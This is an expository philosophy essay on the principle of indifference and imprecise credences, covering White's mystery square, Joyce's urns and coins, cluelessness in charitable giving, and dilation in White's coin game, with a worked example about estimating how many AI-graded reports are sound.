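White concedes that we may be unable to tell which of the judgements is false. An agent can know that indifference is correct and still not know whether to give L1 a credence of 1/2, 1/4 or something else. Novack sees a more serious problem. People who find indifference attractive usually also believe that an agent who knows nothing that bears on two propositions has symmetric evidence about them. White has to deny this, since by stipulation the agent knows nothing that bears on the length or the area. White's broad notion of evidence does allow for some reason, independent of observation, to treat length as more fundamental than area or the reverse. But nobody has a convincing account of what that reason would be, and an agent who is unaware of it can hardly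 use it to set a credence.

Later critics object to how White chains the symmetries together. When evidence supports neither of two propositions more than the other, it may support them equally, or there may be no fact about how the support compares. Only equal support carries over from one pair to the next. Suppose an agent has no idea what colours the marbles in an urn are. The agent seems to have no more reason to expect a black marble than a white one, or than a marble of one exact shade of white. Yet the evidence must support "white" better than "that exact shade of white", so it can't support "black" equally with both. The agent also has no reason to think that whoever filled the urn paid attention to any space of colours, which undercuts the reply that black gets more support than the exact shade because it takes up a larger region of such a space.

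A credal set can represent the same situation for the square. The following set has only two members, which is enough to show how.

| Member | L1 (same as A1) | A2 | A3 | A4 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours small squares | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Favours large squares | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The members differ on whether L1 is more likely than L2 and on whether A1 is more likely than A2, so the agent is not more confident of one than the other in either pair. Both members assign L2 three times the probability of A2, so the agent is definitely more confident of L2 than of A2. These attitudes are consistent.

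If some propositions are incomparable, the principle of indifference faces a difficulty however its defenders define symmetry. If the definition includes incomparable propositions, as White's wording suggests, the principle requires equal credences in cases where the evidence does not support the propositions equally, and in the mystery square its requirements cannot all be met. If symmetry instead means equal support, the principle is consistent and probably true, but it does not apply to the square or to other cases where ignorance makes the propositions incomparable, which are the cases for which people most wanted a rule.

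Novack also accepts both symmetry judgements and rejects the chain, but for another reason, illustrated by an example from Branden Fitelson. A witness glimpses a getaway car, and the police later show the witness a long series of colour swatches. Neighbouring swatches look identical, so the witness never has more reason to think that one matches the car than to think that the next one does. But the series may run from red to blue, and the witness may have excellent reason to think that the first swatch is a better match than the last. Novack argues that an agent can likewise lean neither way between A and B, and neither way between B and C, while leaning clearly towards C over A.

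However, White needs the chain to hold only for the mystery square and cases like it. Neighbouring swatches seem symmetric because the difference in support between them is too small for the witness to detect. There is no similar series of tiny differences between a small square and a large one. The version of indifference that Novack defends is also weaker than White's. If an agent has a precise credence in every proposition, and its credences in A and B are equal, as are those in B and C, then its credences in A and C are equal too. An agent with the pattern of belief that Novack permits therefore cannot have a precise credence in every proposition. Novack recognises this, and says that protecting the principle from the mystery-square argument requires giving up the view that degrees of belief must be probabilities. This defence therefore does not help a researcher who wants indifference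 to supply a precise prior.

### Two even priors for the graded reports

The problem of the square returns when a researcher tries to be indifferent about the graded reports. Suppose again that the grader approves 90% of the sound reports, so that the sound share θ falls from 0.889 to 0 as the false-approval rate f rises from 0 to 0.8. A researcher with no idea where the truth lies might spread credence evenly over the possible shares. The expected share is then the midpoint of the range, about 0.44. Another researcher with the same evidence might spread credence evenly over the possible false-approval rates. In that case the expected share is the average of (0.80 − f) / (0.9 − f) over those rates,

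1 − (0.1/0.8) × ln 9 ≈ 0.73.

The difference arises because every share below one half corresponds to a value of f between 0.7 and 0.8. The researcher who spreads credence evenly over f gives that range a probability of 1/8, and the one who spreads it evenly over the share gives it 9/16. Each can accuse the other of holding a strong opinion without evidence, since the first seems oddly confident that the grader is terrible and the second that most of the reports are sound.

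A third researcher might start with credences from before the approval rate was known, which might seem more principled. The sound share depends on whoever writes the reports, and the false-approval rate depends on the grader, so the researcher might treat the two as independent and spread credence evenly over each, from 0 to 1. Conditionalizing on an approval rate of 80% then gives an expected sound share of about 0.60.

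| Credence spread evenly over | Expected sound share | Probability that most reports are sound |
|---|---|---|
| The sound share | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| The false-approval rate | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Both, before learning the approval rate | 0.60 | 0.68 |

An organisation might act on the reports only if it expected at least 70% of them to be sound. It would then act under the second prior but not under the other two. Averaging the first two, which gives about 0.58, would not avoid the problem, because it applies indifference to the priors themselves and the result depends on which priors somebody happened to list.

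White could say here, as with the square, that at most one of these judgements of symmetry is correct. But the agent could in principle measure the square, and the choice between lengths and areas would soon stop mattering. The likelihood is flat for the graded reports, so the three researchers would keep expecting 0.44, 0.73 and 0.60.

### Balance, weight and specificity

Indifference looks plausible for the three doors and much less so for the grader, although the evidence appears to favour no side in either case. In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), the philosopher James Joyce separates three properties of a body of evidence that help describe this difference. Its balance is how far it supports a proposition rather than counting against it. Its weight is how much relevant evidence there is. Its specificity is how sharply it distinguishes the proposition from the alternatives.

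Three urns illustrate the distinction. Each contains ten balls, all of them black or grey, and somebody is about to draw one.

| Urn | What the agent knows |
|---|---|
| First | Exactly five of the balls are black |
| Second | Somebody chose the number of black balls by a fair lottery over 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 |
| Third | Nothing about the number of black balls |

The evidence favours neither black nor grey in any of the three cases. In the first two, the agent also has good grounds for a precise credence of 1/2 in black. For the second urn, this is because the lottery gives the possible numbers equal chances and their average is five.

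The agent's credence in black is the same for both urns, but it responds differently to evidence. Suppose somebody draws a ball five times, replacing it after each draw, and always gets black. The agent's credence that the next ball will be black stays at 1/2 for the first urn, because the agent already knew how many black balls the urn held. For the second urn it rises to about 0.90. So a precise probability function can reflect the weight of evidence even when the probability it assigns to black does not. On Joyce's account, weight shows up mainly in how stable a credence is when new data arrive.

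The third urn differs in the specificity of the evidence, which gives neither the number of black balls nor the probability of each possible number. A precise Bayesian who treats all the numbers as equally likely will have the same credences as for the second urn and will respond to new draws in the same way, so knowing about the fair lottery will have made no difference. Joyce thinks that this misrepresents the evidence, and that the agent should have a set of probability functions that assign different probabilities to the possible numbers of black balls.

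The graded reports are like the third urn in this respect. A larger batch adds weight to the researcher's evidence about the approval rate, but it doesn't make the evidence about the sound share any more specific.

### Symmetry from chance and symmetry from ignorance

Eva and Stern draw a similar contrast in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, using two coins from an example that White uses to criticise how credal sets respond to new evidence. The agent knows that the first coin, which has heads and tails, is fair, but knows nothing about the bias of the second, which has a black side and a grey side. If everybody seems to have some relevant experience of coins, the agent can be a Martian who has never seen one. The agent has a positive reason to think that heads and tails are equally likely, but merely lacks a reason to think that black and grey are not. Eva and Stern argue that suspending judgement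 seems the right response to the second coin, whereas a precise Bayesian who respects the symmetry must give all four outcomes a credence of 1/2.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Someone completely ignorant about whether A or B is true should be in the same state about A alone. Probabilities cannot work like that, because if A and B are incompatible and each has positive probability, "A or B" is more probable than either alone. As a result, splitting credence evenly over enough possibilities makes every one of them look improbable.

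Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, illustrates the complaint against splitting credence evenly with the claim that Shakespeare's *The Tempest* has 16,633 words. If a reader considers 20,000 lengths plausible and treats them all alike, the claim gets a probability of 1/20,000. The reader would also give a very low probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of *Forbidden Planet*, a film released in 1956. Yet it would be astonishing to learn that he wrote the screenplay, and not at all astonishing to learn that the play has 16,633 words. The low probability for the word count can also lend undue support to a far-fetched theory. Suppose such a theory of Elizabethan drama gives that exact length a probability of 1/100. Once somebody counts the words and gets 16,633, the theory becomes 200 times as probable as before, mostly because the reader had treated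 ignorance of the length as evidence against each possible answer.

The physicist Steven Weinberg also reasoned from an even prior, to explain the value of the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, which existing theories left undetermined. If it were too large, galaxies could not form, and if it were too small, the universe would collapse before observers could appear. Weinberg treated the values between these limits as equally probable in advance, weighted them by the number of galaxies each would allow, and predicted that the observed value would be near the average. Norton objects to treating the values as equally probable, because the lack of a theory does not give each value a low probability, or any probability. Some physicists think the prediction vindicated Weinberg's reasoning, since it was much better than those from existing theories, which missed by about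 120 orders of magnitude, but a successful prediction does not show that ignorance justified the even prior.

Norton concludes that ignorance needs a logic quite different from Bayesianism. Benétreau-Dupin thinks a credal set can do most of what such a logic would do. He proposes a test for the set. For every member and every proposition that could be true or false, some other member must give the proposition the same probability that the first gives its negation. If one member gives a proposition 0.7, another must give it 0.3. A set containing all probability functions passes, and also gives "A" and "A or B" the same range from 0 to 1, as Norton wanted. But it is hard to learn from evidence starting with that set, so Benétreau-Dupin prefers a narrower one. The test does not require any particular width. A set whose members give a proposition 0.49 and 0.51 can pass, while one whose members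 give it 0.1 and 0.8 cannot. In Joyce's terms, the test checks whether the set is balanced, but not how unspecific the evidence is.

### A precise credence for a coin of unknown bias

According to what White calls the chance-grounding thesis, an agent may have a precise credence only on the basis of known chances, and otherwise the agent's credence should spread over all the chances that the evidence leaves open. White presents the thesis as the apparent motive for imprecise credences and criticises it.

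Joyce also rejects the chance-grounding thesis. *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?*, an online discussion of which functions belong in a credal set, describes an example of Joyce's that Andreas Mogensen quotes in *Maximal Cluelessness*. Somebody draws a coin with a black side and a grey side from an urn. For every coin in the urn whose chance of landing grey is x, there is another whose chance is 1 − x. The agent does not know which biases are present. The drawn coin's chance of landing grey could be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance-grounding thesis requires a credence that spans the same range. Joyce says the agent should have a credence of exactly 1/2 that the coin will land grey.

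The reason is simple if every coin is equally likely to be drawn from the urn. Each pair has an average chance of (x + 1 − x)/2, which is 1/2 whatever x is. Functions that assign different probabilities to the urn's contents therefore still assign the same probabilities to the toss.

| Coins in the urn | Grey on one toss | Grey on both of two tosses |
|---|---|---|
| All of them fair | 1/2 | 1/4 |
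| Half with chance 0.2 of grey, half with 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.34 |
| Half that never land grey, half that always do | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An agent whose credal set contains all these functions has a precise credence that the first toss will land grey, but an imprecise credence, from 1/4 to 1/2, that two tosses of the same coin will both land grey. So the credal set still represents the agent's ignorance about the urn, but that ignorance doesn't affect their credence about a single toss.

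A supporter of the chance-grounding thesis could reply that the agent does know a relevant chance, because before the draw the whole process had a 1/2 chance of ending in grey. But by the time of the toss the coin is out of the urn, and its own chance of landing grey may be 0.2 or 0.9. A thesis about present chances would therefore still call for an imprecise credence. It would also have absurd consequences for Mahtani's pack of cards. Once somebody has shuffled the pack, the top card either is or is not a red picture card, so the present chance is 0 or 1, and the thesis would forbid a credence of 3/26. The thesis is more plausible if it allows an agent to rely on the chances of an earlier process, such as the shuffle or the draw, when nothing learned since then makes them irrelevant.

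White's puzzle about pointing at urns at random causes trouble for that version too. In a simple form of the puzzle, one of ten urns contains only black balls and the other nine only grey ones, and the agent does not know which is which. The agent points at an urn at random and somebody draws a ball from it. A credence of 1/10 in black seems obviously right, but nobody knows what chance each urn had of being chosen. Habit, posture or where the agent was looking may have made it nearly certain that the agent would point at the third urn, for example. If precise credences require known chances, the agent's credence in black should perhaps extend from 0 to 1. Much of what people call random selection, including many ordinary draws from a pack of cards, would then fail to justify a precise credence.

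1/10 seems right surely because the agent has no reason to think that the habits behind the pointing have anything to do with the position of the black balls. But this reason appeals to symmetry in what the agent does not know, which the chance-grounding thesis was supposed to exclude. Someone who defends imprecise credences without the thesis can allow a precise credence here, and Joyce's view of the paired coins has the same advantage. But it is hard to say why the symmetry that justifies 1/10 for the urns does not also justify 1/2 for a coin the agent knows nothing about. For that coin too, the hypothesis that the chance of grey is x has a counterpart on which it is 1 − x, and the agent has no more reason to believe one than the other.

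Joyce's best answer is that the agent has evidence for the pairing in the urn case but not in the case of the solitary coin. Somebody who knows how the urn was filled can rule out a probability function on which most of its coins favour grey, but has no evidence to rule out one on which the solitary coin probably favours grey. A believer in indifference will reply that no evidence supports that function either. Whether this lack of support is enough to exclude it depends on the standard for admitting functions to the set.

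The graded reports have a symmetry of the weaker kind. If the researcher gives up the assumption that s is 0.9, each hypothesis about the grader has a mirror image, which swaps the true-approval and false-approval rates and replaces the sound share θ with 1 − θ. Both hypotheses give the same expected approval rate. For example, 80% approval could come from a grader that approves 90% of sound reports and 40% of unsound ones when 80% of the reports are sound, or from one that approves 40% of sound reports and 90% of unsound ones when only 20% are sound. A researcher who gave both members of each pair the same probability would expect exactly half the reports to be sound. But the pairs come from the algebra, and no evidence shows that the two kinds of grader are equally common. Most researchers would in any case assume that the grader approves sound reports more often than unsound ones, which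 rules out one hypothesis in each pair and removes the argument for one half.

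## Which probability functions belong in the set?

Anyone who uses a set of probability functions needs a rule for choosing its members. Joyce includes the functions that the agent takes to be compatible with the total evidence. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, finds "compatible" unclear. It cannot mean that the agent could rationally adopt the function as its own credences, because every member is precise, and Joyce thinks precise credences are the wrong response to this kind of evidence.

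### Non-exclusion and positive support

In a 2026 online exchange, a questioner posting on behalf of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, put two rules to Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who defends imprecise credences. Non-exclusion admits every function consistent with the evidence and with general principles of good reasoning. Positive support admits a function only if somebody has thought of a reason to distribute credence that way.

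The two rules can require different credences in Joyce's urn of paired coins. Suppose that half the coins have a 0.2 chance of landing grey and the other half a 0.8 chance. If the agent knows that every coin had an equal chance of being drawn, both rules require a credence of 1/2 in grey. Now suppose the agent knows only that somebody took out a coin. That person might prefer one kind, even without noticing. A function on which they pick a 0.8 coin three times out of four gives grey a probability of 0.65. Non-exclusion admits that function and others, which together give grey every probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Positive support keeps the credence at 1/2 unless the agent has some reason to suspect a preference.

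For the graded reports, suppose again that the grader approves 90% of sound reports. Its strictness on easy reports suggests a sound share of about 0.875, but if hard reports mislead it more often, the share may be only 0.75. Positive support admits functions based on either consideration or a mix of the two, so the expected share ranges from 0.75 to 0.875. Non-exclusion also admits functions that nobody has given a reason to believe, including one that assigns probability 1 to the grader approving 80% of unsound reports, which widens the range to 0 to 0.889. If an organisation acts only when it expects at least 70% of the reports to be sound, every function in the narrower set meets that threshold, but only some in the wider set do.

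Positive support therefore agrees with the principle of indifference about the urn but not about the reports, where the considerations conflict and nothing determines how to weigh them. Its weakness is that the set depends on which considerations people have thought of. A researcher who thinks of a new worry about the grader may have to widen the set without any new observations.

DiGiovanni accepted neither rule exactly, and suggested starting as a precise Bayesian would and, wherever the choice among several distributions seems arbitrary, including them all. DiGiovanni agreed that Joyce's coin calls for a credence of exactly 1/2, and added that nobody has a complete standard for setting credences, whether precise or imprecise.

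### Why ignorance does not admit everything

Non-exclusion can conflict with comparisons that seem obviously correct. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes an urn that contains only green marbles and a mystery urn whose colours are completely unknown. If one marble is drawn from each, an agent should be more confident that the first will be green than that the mystery marble will be, so every member of the credal set must give the first a higher probability of being green. But if the set spans the whole range from 0 to 1 for the mystery marble being green, one member gives that a probability of 1, which the first marble's probability cannot exceed.

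Leaving out the end points does not solve the problem. Rinard adds a third urn with a million marbles, all green except one. The agent should also be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from the mystery urn, so every member must give the mystery marble a probability below 0.999999 of being green.

Rinard argues that an agent with no evidence should be uncertain, and that this is itself a constraint on the set. The argument is a reply to people who find the full range attractive because they assume that such an agent has no grounds for constraining the set. Excluding a function is also different from denying a possibility, since an agent can exclude the function that assigns probability 1 to green and still think that every marble in the mystery urn might be green.

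The same reasoning removes a few functions from the widest set for the graded reports. A researcher should be more confident that some of the reports are sound than that a particular ticket will win a lottery with a million tickets, which rules out any function that assigns probability 0 to some being sound. But a function that assigns this a probability of one in a thousand could stay, and its expected share of sound reports is still close to 0. Rinard's comparisons show that the set should not include every probability function, but they remove only the ends of the range of expected shares.

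### The argument from arbitrariness

DiGiovanni's main argument for imprecise credences (2025) is that, in hard cases, the principles people endorse and use to set credences only narrow a credence to a range. These principles include fitting the evidence, preferring simpler hypotheses and deferring to people who know more. Someone who picks a single number from that range is favouring one way of weighing the evidence over others for no reason.

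One of DiGiovanni's examples is whether a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. After a lot of thought, someone might find that the arguments support any credence from 0.45 to 0.65 equally well. If forced to bet, they might say 0.55. DiGiovanni denies that this would show that 0.55 was their credence all along, because a number given under pressure need not describe what they ought to believe.

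Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, tries to reach the same conclusion from an everyday case. You ask a friend, who says the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, because nothing the friend knows could justify the later digits. The friend might reply that leaving them out throws away information, or that refusing to guess more decimals is giving up. Clifton expects these replies to sound unconvincing, although people make similar ones against imprecise credences in general. If they fail here, Clifton argues, the only remaining question is how imprecise a credence should be in a particular case.

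Readers raised two objections. The first was that precise credences are an ideal for perfect reasoners, which people can only approximate. The second was that the friend's answer sounds silly because so many digits suggest a very stable estimate. "0.5" might be the average of a wide spread of estimates and "0.50496847" the average of an extremely narrow one, but both are precise. This explains the reaction to the friend without a credal set. We also learn little about large ranges from the example. Carr accepts that human credences may be slightly imprecise because human minds are finite, in the way that a pain might have an intensity between 0.20 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saying that poor evidence spreads a credence over most of the scale is a much stronger claim.

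An appendix to DiGiovanni's argument, written mostly by Clifton, responds to the point about perfect reasoners. Even an agent with unlimited computing power needs a prior, and the principle that simpler theories are more probable may not determine a unique one. For example, it is not obvious whether a physics with 20 kinds of particle and three forces is simpler than one with 17 kinds of particle and four forces. Solomonoff induction measures simplicity exactly, by giving each hypothesis a prior proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis's predictions. But that length depends on the programming language. In a sufficiently odd language, the shortest program that fits everything observed so far may predict that all emeralds will turn blue tomorrow. One could penalise odd languages for being complicated to define, but the size of the penalty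 depends on the language used to define them.

### The edges of the set

A set of probability functions needs boundaries, and these can look as arbitrary as a single precise credence. Carr uses an example of Elga's in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? A defender of imprecise credences might say that any precise answer would be arbitrary and propose a range from 0.2 to 0.8. Carr asks what in the evidence could justify stopping at 0.8 instead of 0.80001.

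The defender could say that both ranges are permissible. But then someone with precise credences can say that several numbers are permissible, and the arbitrariness of choosing among them is no longer an objection. The defender could instead require the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the chances are unknown. Since people almost never know exact chances, nearly all their credences would then be the same, and they could hardly be more confident of one thing than another.

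The range more plausibly has no sharp edges. Rinard compares the problem to sorting shades of colour into definitely red, borderline and definitely not red. No shade is the first borderline one. Giving each function a degree of membership in the set does not solve this, because it still requires a sharp boundary between functions with no membership and functions with a little. Rinard suggests using a range only to say which numbers are definitely not the agent's credence. The ranges 0.00001 to 0.99999 and 0.000011 to 0.99998 can then both accurately describe the same belief, the second slightly more specifically.

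DiGiovanni also thinks that the edges are vague, and distinguishes two kinds of arbitrariness. Choosing an end point of 0.65 instead of 0.66 is an arbitrary way to write down a vague belief, whereas choosing a single credence of 0.55 from the middle of the range adds an opinion that the agent had no reason to hold. Moving an edge from 0.8 to 0.80001 will almost never change a decision, while moving a single credence within a wide range could change many. But an organisation with a threshold of 0.7 might treat a range that starts at 0.69 differently from one that starts at 0.71, and the evidence about the grader is not good enough to choose between them.

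### Weights on the members

Carr argues that if we handle the set's vague edges by giving some functions more weight than others, the imprecise view becomes a precise one. The weight on a function would have to measure something like how confident the agent is that the evidence supports it. But an agent with precise credences can also be uncertain about what the evidence supports. The agent's attitudes to the various functions then reflect how poor the evidence is, and the credence itself can be a single number.

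Suppose a coin could have any bias, and an agent spreads credence evenly over the possible chances of heads. The agent's credence that 100 tosses will give fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, which is 1/606 higher than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce finds it incredible that someone who knows nothing about the coin could have evidence for such a fine comparison. Carr agrees that the evidence may not justify it, but replies that the agent can have these credences and still doubt that they are the right ones, because they describe the agent's state of mind and not the coin.

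Carr also does not accept that a credence should be unsettled when the evidence fails to settle which credence is rational. Suppose I promise you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers, and yours are a borderline case of neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but that doesn't oblige me to pay you in some indeterminate way.

Carr's view faces a difficulty because it does not specify which number to adopt. Carr thinks that it should not, because an agent with poor evidence should withhold judgement about which credences are rational. A researcher could adopt any of the three even priors for the graded reports while doubting that it was the right one. On the most conservative version of the view, the researcher would then act on that prior and ignore the doubts, so the decision could depend on which prior the researcher happened to hold.

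Lassiter (2020), in *Representing credal imprecision*, gives the weights a larger role by proposing a prior over priors. Before a football match, a fan who knows the teams are evenly matched and someone who has never heard of either may both give the first team a 1/2 probability of winning. On Lassiter's account, each person has a probability distribution over how good the teams are, which is narrow for the fan and wide for the other person. The model therefore represents the difference in their evidence even though both have precise credences. If the teams play again, the weights shift towards the estimates that best predicted the results. Lassiter accepts that the starting weights may be partly arbitrary, but argues that nobody can learn anything without some assumptions of this kind.

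That defence works best when data can correct badly chosen weights. For the graded reports, different weights on the three even priors can produce any expected share from 0.44 to 0.73. The priors agree about future approvals, so the weights will never change. The expected share will also stay the same as approvals accumulate, even though the researcher has no good reason for that value. Its stability is therefore not a sign that the credence is well founded.

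DiGiovanni objects that the reasons for being imprecise about the functions usually apply to their weights too. Even equal weights rely on the principle of indifference, so the result again depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities.

Hibshman and Weninger (2021) study an agent that has confidences about its confidences, confidences about those, and so on. They conjecture that if the sets at every level contain all possible probability functions, the highest-level confidences converge on an even spread over the original set, and simulations support this. If they are right, an agent might reach definite weights without choosing them. But the spread is even only when the distance between probability functions is measured by total variation distance. For a coin, this spreads credence evenly over the chances from 0 to 1. After one toss lands heads, the probability that the next will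 too is then 2/3. A spread that is even by another common measure, based on Fisher information, puts more weight near 0 and 1, and the probability becomes 3/4.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

The long-run value of an act is even harder to check than the soundness of a report, because nobody can observe all of the act's consequences or compare them with what would otherwise have happened. Philosophers call the resulting problem cluelessness. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which may change which child some couple conceives. Everything that child does, and the effects of those actions over thousands of years, would then be partly a consequence of the help.

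Greaves shows that these effects probably will not cancel out. If an act has a million independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their total will typically be about 800 times the size of a single effect. That is much smaller than the total would be if all the effects were good, but it could easily be larger than the benefit to the old lady.

Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and argues that it is harmless, because the unknown effects cancel in expectation. We can imagine that helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but we can equally well imagine that not helping her does. Every such story has an exact counterpart with the acts reversed, and it seems clear that both should get the same credence. If that credence is p and the outcomes differ in value by D, together they contribute pD − pD = 0 to the comparison between the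 acts. The argument relies on a form of the principle of indifference. Greaves concedes that nobody knows how to state the correct version of the principle, but thinks we can recognise some cases where it applies.

In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one act will tend to have better unforeseen consequences, different reasons to think that the other will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Saving a child's life affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments rest on different considerations, so swapping the acts does not turn one argument into the other. Greaves sees no plausible principle that would require equal credences in a claim and its negation whenever the arguments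 are inconclusive.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that the distinction works and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The line between the cases is hard to draw. For example, someone might argue that helping strangers in public makes a society more trusting, or that it makes people less self-reliant. There would then be reasons for and against even helping the old lady.

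Greaves considers imprecise credences as a response to complex cluelessness, but allows that it might be right to settle on a precise credence. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) prefers to explain cluelessness by fragile credences, which further thought or evidence could easily change. On this account, a donor can have a precise credence about the long-run effects of mosquito nets and also know that another week of research might change it considerably.

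Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, uses imprecise credences to compare two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. Most people who want to do as much good as possible would choose the Against Malaria Foundation. But researchers disagree about whether preventing child deaths makes the population larger, and a change in population could affect the environment, technology and the risk of human extinction.

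A tiny change in extinction risk would be enough to reverse the ranking. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. This implies that the future contains at least 10^16 lives in expectation, so an increase in the risk of one in ten quadrillion would outweigh saving a child. Mogensen argues that a reasonable credal set should include at least one function on which Make-A-Wish does more good. If an agent may reject an option only when every member of the set favours the same alternative, an impartial donor need not prefer the mosquito nets.

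Mogensen does not need non-exclusion for this argument, since people have offered reasons for thinking that the indirect effects could go either way. But those reasons do not show that at least one sensible way of combining them favours Make-A-Wish. Mogensen admits that it is impossible to prove that the set must be wide enough for the argument to work, partly because nobody has a good theory of which functions belong in it, and appeals to intuition instead. Critics have replied that the intuition that the conclusion is false is much stronger. Mogensen is inclined to agree that something must be wrong with the argument, though it is hard to say what.

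### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni worries about consequences that nobody has thought of, as well as about conflicting arguments. The questioner in the 2026 exchange asked why the hypotheses about these consequences, known collectively as the catch-all, should favour either of two acts. If Joyce's coin deserves a credence of 1/2 because the possibilities are symmetric, perhaps the catch-all should cancel out for the same reason. Anything that broke the symmetry would be a consideration somebody had thought of, and the agent could weigh it with the other known considerations.

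DiGiovanni replied that this conflates two claims. An agent who treats hypotheses asymmetrically plausibly needs to think that they differ in some way, but it is implausible that the agent must be able to name a pair that differ, because there can be general reasons to expect an asymmetry. For example, the hypotheses people have thought of may be a biased sample. If a plan's supporters have looked much harder for its benefits than for its harms, there may be more undiscovered harms than undiscovered benefits, even if nobody can name one of those harms.

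The questioner agreed, but pointed out that a general reason is still something people have thought of. The questioner then asked whether DiGiovanni would treat the catch-all symmetrically if there were no such reasons, and whether biases that could run in either direction would justify only a limited spread of credences.

Even a limited spread of probabilities might be enough for DiGiovanni's purposes. Suppose the unknown effects of an act are worth either M or −M, where M could be enormous for long-run consequences, and that suspicions about bias allow the probability of the good outcome to be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected value of the unknown effects then ranges from −0.2M to 0.2M. If the known benefits are worth less than 0.2M, some probability functions in the credal set will give the act a positive expected value and others a negative one.

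An essay entered in a 2026 competition objects that this would also undermine ordinary decisions, because unknown hypotheses surround even whether a sandwich is safe to eat. DiGiovanni had already answered that people understand how sandwiches work and have eaten plenty of them. The essay replies that knowing some mechanisms cannot limit the effect of unknown ones, and that no past sandwich is exactly like this one. The objection is serious for non-exclusion, which might admit a function on which the sandwich is probably lethal. It is weaker against positive support, because nobody has a reason to believe that function.

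The essay also argues that people can have good reasons they cannot state. Mathematicians, for example, are often right about whether a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. If so, a rule that admits only functions backed by a stated reason may exclude some that belong in the set, and someone's best guess may be less arbitrary than it looks. But proofs eventually show which mathematicians had good intuitions, and nobody has a similar record for judgements about the very long run or about reports that no expert can grade.

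The two sides also disagree about small pieces of evidence. Suppose someone's credence that an AI pause would reduce existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65, and an open letter calling for a pause then grows from 34,000 to 40,000 signatures. If this growth is 1.05 times as likely when a pause would help as when it would not, the lower end rises to only about 0.46. DiGiovanni thinks such weak evidence should leave the question open. Someone with a precise credence of 0.5 would move to about 0.51 and start to favour the pause.

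The essay defends the precise response with an example in which Alice has two hidden piles of objects. There might be weak reasons to think that either pile is heavier, but the author would expect those reasons to balance on average. Alice then takes an object from the left pile, and it is a pebble. The author takes this as slight evidence that the left pile is still heavier, because an object drawn at random from all her objects is more likely to come from the larger pile. A commenter objected that the draw is much better evidence than anything known before it, so it could decide the matter even if the earlier reasons did not balance. A fairer test would be a light wind that blows a little dust from one pile to the other, because anyone who would bet on the basis of the dust must have thought that the earlier reasons balanced almost exactly.

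## How do sets of probabilities respond to new evidence?

Slight evidence hardly changes a wide range of credences. White describes a game in which evidence that seems irrelevant turns an exact credence into the widest possible range. This happens because the ordinary rule for updating a credal set conditionalizes each member separately. The same rule can also prevent a set from narrowing, however much evidence arrives.

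### White's coin game

In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey retells the game with two players. Mark knows that Jack's coin is fair. Mark has no evidence about some proposition p, but Jack knows whether it is true. Jack paints the coin so that Mark cannot tell heads from tails, writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, and tells Mark that the true one is on the heads side. Jack tosses the coin, and it lands with "p" facing up.

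Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true. Suppose that before the toss Mark had a credence of exactly 1/2 in heads, and a credal set that gave p every probability from 0 to 1. Take a member that gives p the probability x and treats the toss as independent of p. The coin can show "p" in two ways:

heads, and p is true: x/2
tails, and p is false: (1 − x)/2.

These add up to 1/2, so the member's new probability for heads is (x/2)/(1/2), which is x. If the coin had shown "not p", the new probability would have been 1 − x.

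| Member's probability for p | Heads, before the toss | Heads, after seeing "p" | Heads, after seeing "not p" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, Mark's credence in heads widens from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever side is showing. When a credence widens whichever way the new evidence turns out, this is called dilation. Ellsberg's urn was not a case of dilation, because learning "not yellow" widened the credence in red, but learning "yellow" would have reduced it to exactly 0.

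White argues that something must have gone wrong, because these five claims cannot all be true:

1. Before the toss, Mark's credence in p ranges from 0 to 1.
2. Before the toss, Mark's credence in heads is 1/2.
3. After the toss, Mark has the same credence in p as in heads.
4. The toss does not change Mark's credence in p.
5. The toss does not change Mark's credence in heads.

If Mark's credence in heads starts at 1/2 and does not change, his credence in p must be 1/2 after the toss. If the toss did not change that credence either, it was also 1/2 before the toss, which contradicts the assumption that it was a range, however narrow.

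Hardly anyone disputes that Mark should begin with a credence of 1/2 in heads, or that he should end with the same credence in p as in heads. It would be odd for the toss to sharpen his credence in p to 1/2, since how the coin lands is not evidence about p. Under the standard rule for credal sets, his credence in heads therefore changes instead. White thinks this is absurd and concludes that Mark should have had a precise credence in p from the start.

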